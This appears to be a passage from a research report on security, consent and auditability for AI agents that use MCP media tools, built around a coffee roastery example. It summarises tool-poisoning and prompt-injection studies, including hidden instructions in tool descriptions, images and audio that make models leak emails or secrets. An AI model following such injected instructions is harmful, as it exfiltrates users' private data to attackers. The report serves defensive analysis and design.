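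The confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. That figure is a better measure than 8,422 of how common the problem is, but it is probably too low, because a version of SCAN-MCP with looser filters confirmed eight more chains in the same sample. Twenty chain reports are too few to show that 95% of the 8,422 are real. None of the 20 came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 31% of all chain reports. The results are therefore least certain for very broad connectors, where one company's tools alone can form a whole chain.

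The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so the sample predates many of today's hosted media services. They looked only for chains within one server. Chains between servers are harder to study because data can pass through files, web requests or the conversation.

That leaves out most of the combinations in the roastery's assistant. Suppose each of its four servers has nine tools. The number of ordered pairs among *n* tools is:

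pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1)

The nine tools on each server form 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs, or 288 across all four servers. Together, the 36 tools form 36 × 35 = 1,260 pairs, so 972 of them (77%) join tools from different services. Most pairs are harmless, but SCAN-MCP would examine none of the 972, and the leaked hotel deal depends on one of them.

### Hostile tool descriptions

The roastery example involved no attacker, but an attacker can also build a chain on purpose. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, describes a weather server whose hidden text makes the model take private emails from a Gmail server.

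Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats outside text or media as instructions. It works across services because the model reads the descriptions of all the connected tools together. If the owner adds a free sound-effects server run by an attacker, the attacker could use the tool's description to instruct the model to include the newest document from the file store in every audio order. This works even if the owner never uses the sound-effects tool. As in the confused deputy problem, the other services receive properly authorized calls that serve the attacker.

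Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often models follow instructions hidden in poisoned tool descriptions. They took 45 real servers with 353 tools, added poisoned descriptions and gave 20 model configurations ordinary requests, in 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the model that refused most often did so less than 3% of the time.

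The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. At the roastery, a similar attack could leave a narration intact but save it to the wrong folder.

Those models are now old, and the test recorded only which calls they chose. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the calls that models chose. They planted a secret in a folder, connected one legitimate server and one malicious one, and watched for attempts to read the secret or send data to an address they controlled. In July 2026, they tested 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 software setups, 11 of which were frameworks (code libraries for building agents).

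| Model | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |
| All 18 models | 2,113 of 9,215 | 22.9% |

In 255 of the 2,113 successes, the secret itself reached the researchers' address. That number is a minimum, because about half of the successes were calls to dummy tools that couldn't send anything.

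The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not a reliable measure of progress. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first study and 3.6% in the second, so the attacks and scoring must differ a great deal. Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable. In that test, the rates for Anthropic's three newest models were all below 2%, while those for two older ones were 12.5% and 14.5%. The rate for Mistral's models rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

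When the researchers repeated the whole test, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result, so a rate of 1.5% doesn't mean that each attempt has a 1.5% chance of succeeding. An attacker who finds wording that works on a model can probably use it again. All the attacks were based on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, so new attacks could succeed more often.

The study found little difference between most of the frameworks. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the choice of client matters more than the model. They compared seven finished applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and used the same model in all but one. Their results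 show that applications differ, but can't show that models matter less, because the model barely varied. Finished applications can also add warnings and approval screens that a framework lacks, so both findings may be right about the software they cover.

### Instructions hidden in text, pictures and sound

A trustworthy tool can also return malicious content. If a supplier's document in the file store contains an instruction addressed to AI assistants, the agent will read that instruction along with the supplier's prices.

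Models also vary widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) placed hostile text in material that agents used for legal work. The attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, when each ran in its own developer's agent software. One of the most effective attacks made the agent send confidential messages to the wrong recipient. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested many smaller models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs went wrong.

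Images can also carry instructions if the host shows them to the model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, added a line of text to the top of an image and used another AI model to keep rewording it until the attack worked. The target model had to make one specific tool call, with every input correct, while answering an unrelated question about the image. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the earlier methods they tried exceeded 18% on these models.

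The attacker could test up to 1,600 wordings per image, more than most attackers could try on a stranger's assistant. When the researchers used images prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 against other models, the success rate fell to 20% for GPT-5.5 and 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) found that text attacks were much less successful when converted to images. Their success rate fell from nearly 100% to 17.8% on GPT-5.4 mini and 10.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is probably because models treat words in an image as something to describe, so an attack has to be designed around that tendency. The Repeat-After-Me attack does this by showing the model the exact reply to copy.

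Audio can also carry hostile instructions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters recordings so that the changes sound like a natural echo. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 models that process audio directly. The attacker needed access to the inner workings of the target model or a closely related one, which are public for many audio models. The method also worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that played hostile instructions over a user's live speech and succeeded 69.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. This second attack threatens spoken conversations more than finished files.

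These results make it harder to check safely what the agent ordered. A model that receives only a link to the narration isn't exposed to instructions hidden in the audio. If the host gives the model the audio to check for mistakes, such as a mispronounced name, the model may also follow a hidden instruction. The risk is probably small for a narration from a well-known service, because an attacker would have to control the service or tamper with the file. It is greater for recordings and pictures that strangers send to the roastery.

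### Checking and pinning tool descriptions

The simplest defence is to read a tool's description before using it and then make sure it doesn't change. To pin a description, the host hashes it and the input schema together when the owner approves the tool, and again each time it fetches the tool list. If the hash differs, the host blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the new version.

Pinning would stop an attack in which a sound-effects server's description is changed after a month of normal operation. It doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, so the first review has to catch that. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they mentioned another tool by name. At that rate, the roastery's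 36 tools would produce two or three false alarms, which is manageable. The 25 missed attacks are a larger problem, and some of them put the instruction in a tool's result, which neither the scanner nor pinning checks.

Frequent updates make pinning tiresome. ElevenLabs added 63 tools to its hosted connector in November 2026, and an owner who had to approve each one would soon stop reading what they were approving.

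A rule against duplicate names is simpler. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the test, refuses to load a tool whose name matches one from another server. The rule blocked 14 of the 45 attacks and reduced the overall success rate to 16.6%, although the framework's developers hadn't intended it as a defence against poisoning. An attacker can get around it by choosing an unused name.

It is unclear who should do this work. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library should pass on descriptions unchanged.

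Better models would solve only part of the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that, in a browser-based relative of MCP, newer models resisted several kinds of misleading description better than older ones. Two attacks on how tools register with the browser still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time.

### Admitting only attested servers

A host can also refuse to use any server that a trusted party hasn't vouched for. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system from Enclawed, Metere's employer. The server publishes a small signed file that gives its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host checks the signature against its own list of trusted signers. It also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and records every decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

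For the roastery, the closed list is the more useful part. If the list allows only speech generation at the voice service, a hostile description can still lead the model to try to delete the phone agent, but the host won't send the call. In Metere's test, an AI model invented 27,025 tool names to get past the list, and the host rejected all of them. This result was close to guaranteed because the list accepts only exact matches. It confirms that the check works as designed, but doesn't show what an agent can do with the tools on the list.

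Metere acknowledges that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools or inspect the content passing through the connection. In the hotel example, neither the voice service nor the file store is malicious and the agent uses only permitted tools, so the secret would pass every check. The sensitivity levels don't help much, because they describe what a server may receive in general. The host would still have to detect that one sentence in an ordinary script came from a confidential document.

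The signatures also need wide adoption to be useful. Public servers, including the Google servers that prompted the project, don't yet publish these files. Enclawed's software connects to Gmail through its own signed add-on, which supplies the list of permitted tools. The owner can already get part of this benefit by switching off unneeded tools in the assistant.

### Keeping private data away from publishing tools

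The hotel secret leaked because one agent could both read private notes and send text to outside services. Removing either ability breaks the chain.

The owner could make a campaign folder with the slogan, the prices and approved facts, and let the agent read nothing else. This works only if the file store offers permissions for single folders. If the owner writes the script, the agent may need only permission to save files.

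For jobs that require private documents, the owner could use two separate assistants. The first can read the notes but has no connection to the voice service or the website's folder. The owner checks the finished script and pastes it into the second, which can order and publish the narration but can't open the notes. This also protects against hostile instructions hidden in the notes, because the assistant that reads them has no tool for publishing the notes.

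Splitting the job is less convenient because the owner has to connect two halves that an agent was supposed to handle alone. The owner can also still miss the sentence about the hotel. If the assistant remembers facts from earlier conversations, the owner has to turn that feature off or use separate accounts.

Private data can also reach the model through tools that seem unrelated to that data. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found leaks in more than 10%. These servers could pass passwords, API keys or personal details to the model in a result or an error message. A publishing assistant with no access to the file store might therefore still receive a secret that it could send elsewhere.

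A weaker version of this defence keeps one agent and asks the owner to approve everything it sends out, but the owner may not see all of it. In the applications that Huang and colleagues compared, Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. An owner could therefore approve an input without seeing the stolen data in it.

### Which files can a local media server read?

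A hosted voice service can't open files on the owner's computer by itself, but a local server normally has the same access as the person who started it, which may include photographs, tax records and passwords saved in text files.

Some media tools take a file as input. ElevenLabs' older local server, for example, can transcribe a recording or copy a voice from one, which requires reading the recording and sending it to ElevenLabs. If a hostile instruction changes the file path, the server could read a private voice memo instead.

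ElevenLabs lets users set a base folder for this server, which is the Desktop by default. The setting applies to relative paths such as `interview.wav`, which don't give the file's full location. The instructions don't mention any rule against full paths to other folders, so the owner shouldn't rely on the setting to restrict access to them. The Desktop is also a poor default because many people keep private documents there.

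A real boundary has to come from the operating system. The owner can run the server under a separate user account, or in a container (an isolated environment for one program) that can open only the campaign folder. The ElevenLabs server can return audio without saving it, which suits a container, but it would still need permission to read any recording it transcribes.

The developers of a local server can also check each file path before opening it. Zha and colleagues found a browser-control server that let an agent visit an attacker's page, click the page's file button and upload a private file from the computer. The developers first considered the problem outside their responsibility, but about two weeks later they changed how the upload tool handles file paths.

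Restricting a voice server to a campaign folder stops it from reading files elsewhere, but another tool can move those files into the folder. For example, an agent that also has access to a general file-management server could copy a voice memo into the campaign folder and then ask the voice server to transcribe it. Neither step would violate either server's restrictions, so the owner has to set the same boundary for every local server that can read or copy files.

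## Whose consent is needed when an agent uses a voice, a face or a song?

A voice server that can open only one campaign folder can still copy any voice recorded there. Suppose the roastery's founder sold the business last year, and the new owner wants an AI copy of the founder's voice to narrate the advertisement. The agent needs permission from the owner to use the voice service and from the founder to use their voice.

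OAuth establishes only the owner's permission. The founder never sees the consent page, and the access token would be just as valid if the founder had refused. Because a scope can't specify a voice, the token contains nothing about the founder. Unless the voice service has another way to check the founder's consent, it has to rely on what the owner says.

### How services check the speaker's consent

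ElevenLabs makes two kinds of voice clone. For an instant clone, its model uses a short recording, often under two minutes, as a reference whenever it generates speech. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs trains the model further on at least about 30 minutes of audio, which gives a closer and more consistent likeness.

ElevenLabs lets customers make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned (*Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*). The speaker records short samples, which ElevenLabs compares with the longer recordings. The founder would therefore have to make the clone on their own account and share it with the owner through a private link.

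ElevenLabs' documents are inconsistent about whether instant voice clones require a voice-captcha, a live speaking test. *Voice cloning* describes the captcha for both instant and professional clones. But the steps in *Instant Voice Cloning* are to upload the audio, confirm having the right and consent to clone the voice, and save it. Elsewhere, ElevenLabs mentions the captcha only for professional clones. Most instant clones probably need just the declaration, with further verification in selected cases. This is consistent with the developer instructions in *Create IVC voice*, where the reply to a cloning request indicates whether the new voice requires verification. Verification is always required if the samples match a protected voice in the company's public Voice Library.

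A declaration is weak evidence of consent. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, noted that an earlier ElevenLabs policy required explicit prior consent but did not specify what would prove it. ElevenLabs acknowledges that the captcha shows only that the requester was present and took part, not that the recording is theirs.

ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes another safeguard, which blocks clones that resemble prominent public figures. This may protect a head of government, but it won't help someone less well known, such as the founder of a small roastery.

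D-ID makes talking avatars from footage of a person and requires that person's consent. According to D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar*, the person must record a consent statement live on a webcam and read out a passcode from the screen. D-ID compares the words with the script and the face with the avatar footage, and uses another company's tool to check the voice. An agent with only an old video of the person couldn't complete these steps. But D-ID saves the consent for use with future avatars, so the customer might be able to make a second one without asking the person again.

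For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports examined products from six companies, including ElevenLabs and Speechify, and found that four lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning. The Consumer Federation of America argued in a complaint against Speechify that letting users certify their own right to clone a voice gave no meaningful protection.

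Until 23 September 2026, a developer cloning a voice through Speechify could send a name and an email address as evidence of consent, according to the company's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Now the speaker has to read out a phrase that Speechify issues. *Voice cloning consent* explains that Speechify compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice being cloned, then keeps it as a record. Because Speechify enforces this in its API, an agent can't avoid the check by bypassing the website. OpenAI also requires a separate consent recording when a developer creates a voice from a sample, and limits the feature to eligible customers.

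### Which checks still apply through MCP?

ElevenLabs' older local server offered voice cloning as a tool. The code in Glama's *voice_clone* accepts a name, a list of audio files and an optional description, but neither it nor the API command it calls has an input for consent. On the website, the owner has to declare that they have permission. Through the tool, an agent could submit a recording of the founder's retirement speech without anyone making that declaration, although ElevenLabs' terms would still bind the owner.

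ElevenLabs can require verification after a voice is cloned, but the tool doesn't pass the verification part of the API's reply to the model. It returns the message "Voice cloned successfully" with the voice's name, identifier, category and description. The agent might therefore report that the founder's voice is ready before ElevenLabs lets anyone use it.

ElevenLabs has deprecated this server, but developers can still use it. ElevenLabs' newer instructions for it restrict input files to the base folder, even if the agent supplies a full path. This closes the gap in older versions, but it doesn't help if the speech is in that folder.

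The hosted server probably doesn't offer voice cloning. ElevenLabs advertises the server for generating voice, music, images and video, and its guide to agent tools lists speech generation but no cloning. According to Releasebot, the tools added in November are for building and inspecting phone agents. None of these sources lists all the creative tools, but after signing in, a user can check whether cloning is in the connector's tool list.

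An agent without a cloning tool may still be able to use a clone that somebody has already saved. According to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*, customers can share instant clones only within their workspace. They can share a professional clone with anyone who has the link, or publish it in the Voice Library, where strangers can use it and the speaker can earn money.

Speakers who publish a voice in ElevenLabs' Voice Library can turn on Live Moderation, which checks the text of each request against a list of prohibited categories. The company's *Voice Library Addendum* warns that this feature may slow generation and isn't guaranteed to work.

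| ElevenLabs check | When it happens | Does it apply through MCP? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of consent | Instant cloning on the website | No, the local server's tool omits it |
| Speaker verification | Professional cloning and some instant cloning | Yes for a new clone that needs it, but ElevenLabs describes no repeat when an agent uses a saved one |
| Block on public figures | Cloning | Probably, because it examines the voice itself |
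| Live Moderation | Each request, if the speaker enabled it | Probably, because it examines the requested text |
| Use policy | At all times | Yes |

The last row comes from ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers people who reach the service through a reseller or another company's product. The policy also links to a form for reporting unauthorized use of a voice, but the founder can use it only after finding out about the advertisement.

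### Rights in an uploaded song

A song can involve several people's rights. Suno's connector lets an assistant turn a voice memo into a full track, make covers and mashups, and add a saved voice. One of its suggested prompts for developing a memo ends with "Keep my melody."

If the memo contains a tune that a friend of the memo's owner wrote and sang, the friend probably owns the copyright in both the tune and the performance. The friend may also have rights over the use of their voice. Replacing the friend's voice with another would leave the melody in place, so the memo's owner would still need permission to use the melody.

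Suno's setup page doesn't mention a declaration of rights or an ownership check. Suno may require either when a file is uploaded, but a declaration would again come from the account holder. A service could compare uploads with released recordings, which might catch a famous song but not the friend's unpublished tune. The roastery can avoid the problem by requesting its instrumental track with a written description instead of an upload.

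### The founder's voice, from clone to withdrawal

Suppose the founder agrees, makes a professional clone and sends the owner the link. The owner's agent then writes a script in which the founder claims to drink this coffee every morning, although the founder gave up coffee years ago. The founder consented to a clone, and perhaps to an advertisement, but not to that claim. Live Moderation is designed for prohibited categories of text, which are unlikely to include a false claim about drinking coffee.

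*Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, proposes tying consent to a particular context. The speaker reads a new sentence into a microphone, naming the model and agreeing to its use. Hugging Face admits that someone could fake this recording with another speech generator. The sentence could also name the advertisement, but the founder would still need to see the script.

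The safest arrangement, which needs no new technology, is for the owner to send the script to the founder, who generates the narration on their own account and returns the audio file. The founder sees every word, and the owner's agent never has access to the clone. But the agent has to wait for the founder whenever the script changes.

A voice service could instead store a hash of each approved script and refuse to read any other text in that voice. The agent could then order five readings of the same script overnight with one approval, but changing "Friday" to "Thursday" would require a new approval. None of the services above describes such a check.

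If the founder withdraws consent in April, after the advertisement has gone out, deleting the clone stops new narrations but leaves the old ones in place. For voices in its public library, ElevenLabs lets the speaker choose a notice period in advance, which the speaker can later lengthen but not shorten. If the period is 30 days, customers who have already added the voice can keep using it for that long, so an agent that makes one new version a night could produce 30 more advertisements after the founder's decision. Under ElevenLabs' terms, customers can keep using everything generated before the period ends.

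Those terms cover the library, but ElevenLabs' sharing instructions describe no notice period for private links. The founder and the owner should therefore agree in writing on what happens to the clone and the finished file, which may already be on the roastery's website and at a radio station when consent is withdrawn. MCP has no standard message for withdrawing a speaker's consent, so an agent working overnight would continue unless its owner or the voice service stopped it.

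### The law in the EU and four US states

The EU has no single right that gives people control over their voice or likeness. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, treats an identifiable person's voice or face as personal data. Whoever decides why and how to use that data, which for the advertisement is the roastery, needs a legal basis. The voice service has duties too, whether it acts on the roastery's instructions or uses the recordings for its own purposes.

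If the roastery relies on consent, the founder can withdraw it at any time. Use before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the roastery would normally have to stop running the advertisement. A contract may provide a different legal basis, which is another reason to put the agreement in writing. The EU's AI Act adds labelling duties but doesn't require the speaker's consent.

National law can go further. In August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay the German dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann €4,000 for publishing an AI imitation of his voice. The YouTuber was liable even though software had produced the imitation.

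US law varies by state:

| State | Rules in force | Whom they mainly bind |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | The ELVIS Act, since 1 July 2024, protects real and simulated voices | The user, and services whose primary purpose is unauthorized copying |
| California | Advertisers need consent to use a person's voice or likeness; since 1 January 2025, courts can't enforce some vague contracts for digital replicas | The user, and whoever hires the performer |
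| New York | Advertisers need written consent to use a person's voice or picture | The user, and possibly the media service |
| Illinois | Since 2008, companies need a written release to collect voiceprints or face scans; since 1 January 2025, a further law restricts unauthorized digital replicas | The company that collects the data; the user, and those who knowingly assist |

California's advertising statute covers voice clones less clearly than Tennessee's does. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court read the California statute as covering a person's actual voice but not an imitation. The court still protected the singer Bette Midler's well-known voice on other grounds, but a roastery's founder might not be famous enough to rely on them.

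California's contract rule comes closest to requiring consent to a particular script. It applies when a replica replaces work the person would have done themselves. The part of the contract allowing the replica is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable precision and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person. New York has a similar rule that took effect the same day.

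Both media services and their users can face legal claims. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors to pursue state-law claims against Lovo, a voice company they accuse of cloning their voices without permission. ElevenLabs bars Illinois residents from sharing their voices in its library, and a speaker who moves there must remove their voice. The company gives no reason in its terms, but the state's biometric law is a plausible one.

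None of these state laws singles out the host company. A host that only forwards a script has a good argument that the user made the advertisement. That argument weakens, especially in Illinois, if the founder has complained and the host knowingly continues to help. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right over digital replicas, but it was still advancing through Congress in November 2026, according to the software developer Fora Soft.

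### When should a service check consent?

A reliable consent check when a voice is cloned stops a stranger from turning a stolen recording into a usable voice. It also suits people who use their own clones, since an author narrating an audiobook would gain little from confirming every paragraph. A phone agent that composes its replies while a customer waits can't ask the speaker to approve each one. For simpler jobs, repeated requests could lead the speaker to approve them out of habit.

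But a check at cloning can't cover later decisions about how to use the clone. The founder's clone works equally well for an approved script and for an invented endorsement. It may also keep working after the founder withdraws consent or someone steals the owner's token. Agents make these problems worse because they can write many scripts and order recordings of them before anyone reads one.

A service could check every generation without asking the speaker each time. It could store the founder's terms, such as the approved scripts and an end date of 30 June, and automatically compare each request with them. Live Moderation already examines each request, so the added delay needn't be too long. The service still couldn't control where the owner publishes the file.

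If a cloned voice belongs to the account holder, verifying the speaker at the time of cloning is probably enough for ordinary use, with the host's approval prompts as a second safeguard. If the voice belongs to someone else, those prompts still go only to the account holder, who can approve the request but can't consent for the speaker.

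## Can anyone reconstruct what an agent did across many tools?

Suppose the owner's agent uses a clone of the founder's voice to make the advertisement on 2 March. The founder hears it on the radio on 20 April, including the false claim about drinking this coffee every morning, and asks who wrote that line and who approved it. Several companies each hold part of the answer, and they keep different records for different lengths of time.

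### What each party records

| Party | What it can record | What it misses | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host: Claude, Enterprise plan | Prompts, replies, tool calls, text results | The model's reasoning, images, tool descriptions | 6 years by default for sessions on a user's computer |
| Host: ChatGPT, Enterprise plan | Messages and tool calls | What a service does after a call | 30 days in the compliance logs |
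| Company administrator | Sign-ins, invitations, deleted conversations | The text of conversations, tool calls | 180 days in Claude's audit export |
| Authorization server | Sign-ins, consent, tokens issued | What the agent does with a token | The operator decides |
| Media server | Account, application, tool inputs, finished file | The conversation, the owner's approval | The service decides |
| Model company behind a reseller | The prompt, the reseller's account | The owner, the agent | Depends on its contract with the reseller |
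| Billing system | Amount, account, date | The script, the agent | Often several years, for tax purposes |

The first three rows describe products that Anthropic and OpenAI document. The others describe what each party can record, because MCP sets no retention period. ElevenLabs, for example, has a permission for downloading past recordings, so it must keep at least some finished speech.

Anthropic provides the most detailed record. Its *Retrieve session transcripts* explains how a company on the Enterprise plan can fetch what its employees asked and what Claude did. In Claude Cowork, an agent for longer jobs, each connector call appears under a name that combines the server and the tool, such as `mcp__voice__text_to_speech`. The advertisement's script, at a few hundred characters, is well within the default limit of 10,000 bytes per input. But if the voice service returned the audio inside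 its message, the transcript would show only a placeholder, because transcripts include only text.

These transcripts depend on the Compliance API, which administrators use to retrieve them. If a company turned it on after the founder complained, it would find no transcripts from 2 March.

OpenAI spreads similar information over several logs. The *OpenAI Compliance Platform* guide from Fivetran, which copies data between business systems, lists separate logs for conversation messages, apps and app authorizations. Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, notes that calls to MCP tools appear in the app log. OpenAI keeps this data for 30 days and tells customers who need it longer to download it continuously. By 20 April, 49 days after the advertisement, the compliance logs would be gone unless the customer had saved them, though the conversation might still be in the user's chat history.

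The administrator's audit export contains much less. It includes identifiers for conversations but not their titles or contents, and none of the events Anthropic lists is a tool call. According to Anthropic, a separate activity feed, kept for six years, also records whether an administrator approved employees' requests for a connector. That could help an agency find out who approved the voice service, but not what anyone did with it.

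The roastery's owner works alone and probably has none of these products, but can scroll back through their own chat if they haven't deleted it. Anthropic logs the inputs and responses of connector calls, but it offers the retrieval tools above to business customers.

### Matching records from different companies

The July 2026 revision of MCP documents a standard place for a trace identifier, a value attached to related requests so that someone can match their records later. Cole (2025) proposed this in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does and sending those records to a monitoring system. Several MCP software kits already passed OpenTelemetry identifiers along, and Cole wanted developers to use the same name for the field.

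The identifier goes into the `_meta` field of a call:

```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
  }
}
```

`traceparent` has four parts, separated by hyphens. The first, `00`, is the format version. The next 32 characters identify the whole job, and the 16 after that identify the step that made this call. The final `01` means the sender recorded the step. A request can also carry `tracestate`, which holds data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage`, which holds labels such as the name of a campaign.

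If the host uses the same 32-character trace ID for every call it makes for the advertisement, one search for that ID finds the matching entries at the voice service, the music service, the image and video service and the file store. The Model Context Protocol describes a trace that continues through the server to whatever the server calls next, which could include the company whose model a reseller provides.

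All of this is optional. Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the official Python kit, explains that the identifier passes automatically when both sides use the kit. A server built with the kit also records each call. The standard fields include the method, the tool's name and the request number, but not the user, the script or the voice. The record is lost immediately unless the server's operator has installed an exporter, which sends it to storage. The host and the voice service could therefore both follow the documentation and still have no records to match in April.

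Without a trace identifier, an investigator has to use times. Suppose the voice service handles 50 orders a second and its clock may differ from the host's by up to 2 seconds in either direction. A search by time alone has to cover 4 seconds:

candidates = 50 orders per second × 4 seconds = 200 orders

Matching records by the owner's account as well as by time usually leaves one candidate. Times are much less useful when one account runs several agents or when a job is slow. In Anthropic's transcripts for sessions on a user's computer, every message from one request to the model carries the time of that request. The recorded time of an order for the clip could therefore be more than four minutes earlier than the time the video service recorded for finishing it.

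Request numbers are even less reliable for identifying a purchase. The narration in the earlier example was request 7, but other clients can use the same number for their own purchases. If a client resends an order after a failed connection, the order gets a new number, so one purchase can have two.

The session identifier that Model Context Protocol removed in July would have helped here, because it grouped all the calls a client made to one server. But it didn't group calls across servers, so a trace identifier is more useful for the advertisement if the services keep it.

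### MCP's own logging feature

MCP also has a logging feature, but it is meant for diagnostics rather than audit records. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes how a server can send diagnostic messages to the client while handling a request. The messages have eight severity levels, from `debug` to `emergency`, and the server may send them only if the client has asked for them in that request. A voice server could use one to report that its speech model is overloaded.

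Such a message would be of little use to the founder. It must not contain credentials or information that identifies a person, so it couldn't name the owner or the speaker. The client also doesn't have to save the messages.

The July revision deprecated logging, which means that new software shouldn't adopt it. Model Context Protocol's stated reasons are that developers already have established alternatives and that logging complicated every client and server more than its value justified. Local servers can instead write to standard error, an output channel for diagnostic text, and other servers can use OpenTelemetry. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) registry of deprecated features, the earliest revision that could remove logging is the first one on or after 28 July 2027, so the release planned for March 2027 will still include it.

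The replacements change who receives the messages. Logging sent them to the client over the same connection as the result. A hosted service that uses OpenTelemetry sends them to a system it chooses, which the owner normally can't see. According to the Model Context Protocol's migration notes for its Python kit, nothing in the protocol replaces logging. The loss is small for an investigation, because the log messages contained so little about who did what.

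### Following one line of the script

In the best case, every company has kept its records and hands them over. The owner asked the agent to write the script, order the narration and save it. The owner ordered the clip through a reseller. The entries below are invented.

| Recorded time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00:05 | Host | Call to `text_to_speech` with the founder's voice and the full script |
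| 21:00:11 | Host | Result: a link to `n7.wav` |
| 21:00:14 | Voice service | Finished `n7.wav` for the owner's account, request 7 |
| 21:00:20 | Host | Call to the upload tool with the link to `n7.wav` |
| 21:00:22 | File store | Saved `narration.wav` for the owner's account |
| 21:02:10 | Reseller | Video order from the owner's account |
| 21:02:11 | Model company | Video order from the reseller's account |
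| 31 March | Billing | One reading, $0.40, and one clip, $4.00 |

According to these times, the host received the narration three seconds before the voice service finished it, so the voice service's clock must be at least three seconds ahead of the host's. An investigator can still link the records by file name, because `n7.wav` appears in the voice service's entry, in the result and in the call to the upload tool. The investigator can therefore be fairly confident that this conversation produced the recording and put it in the file store.

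The model company's log entry shows only the reseller's account. If the reseller sent 40 video orders in that minute, the model company can't tell which one was the roastery's. The reseller may have a log that matches the roastery's order to the model company's entry. A trace identifier would also link them if the reseller passed it on.

The records have a second gap at the owner's editing program, which doesn't use MCP. They show that the agent saved a narration, but the owner might have put a different one in the finished film. Someone has to listen to both and compare them, unless the file carries a mark of its origin.

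The founder can also answer only part of the first question from these records, which show that the model put the false line into the script but not why. Anthropic's transcripts leave out the model's reasoning and the tool descriptions, and replace the system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model) with a short notice. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording these instructions opt-in.

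The missing tool descriptions matter most if someone suspects an attack. A poisoned description could have contained an instruction to add a personal endorsement to every script. The transcript would show the endorsement in an otherwise normal order, but not the instruction that caused it. A host that pins descriptions could at least show whether they had changed since the owner approved them. Finding out what they contained would require a dated copy of each one.

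### Which agent acted, and did anyone approve it?

The voice service's log entry records the owner's account and perhaps the application. MCP recommends that clients identify themselves on each request but doesn't require it, and a client can declare any name. The access token is better evidence because an authorization server issued it to a particular user and application.

That still doesn't identify the agent. Suppose the owner had also scheduled another agent to record a new greeting for the roastery's answering machine that evening. Both agents would use the same connection, so their orders would reach the voice service under one user and one application. The scripts would distinguish the two orders, but the service couldn't attribute either to a particular run.

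Anthropic's own records make it possible to reconstruct what an agent did across many tools. A Cowork session in the cloud belongs to either a user or an agent. When a scheduled task runs, its session has an `agent_id` for the agent and, where Anthropic has recorded one, a `started_by_user` for the person behind it. Companies can use this delegation record today, but it doesn't include the task's name or schedule, and MCP has no standard field for passing the record to the voice service.

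The founder's second question was whether anyone approved the line. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a stream of events available to Team and Enterprise customers. The events show whether the user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether it ran automatically. An identifier called `prompt.id` links everything that followed from one prompt. Anthropic says that if a classifier made the decision, its verdict appears in a separate field, so an investigator can tell that software approved the reading.

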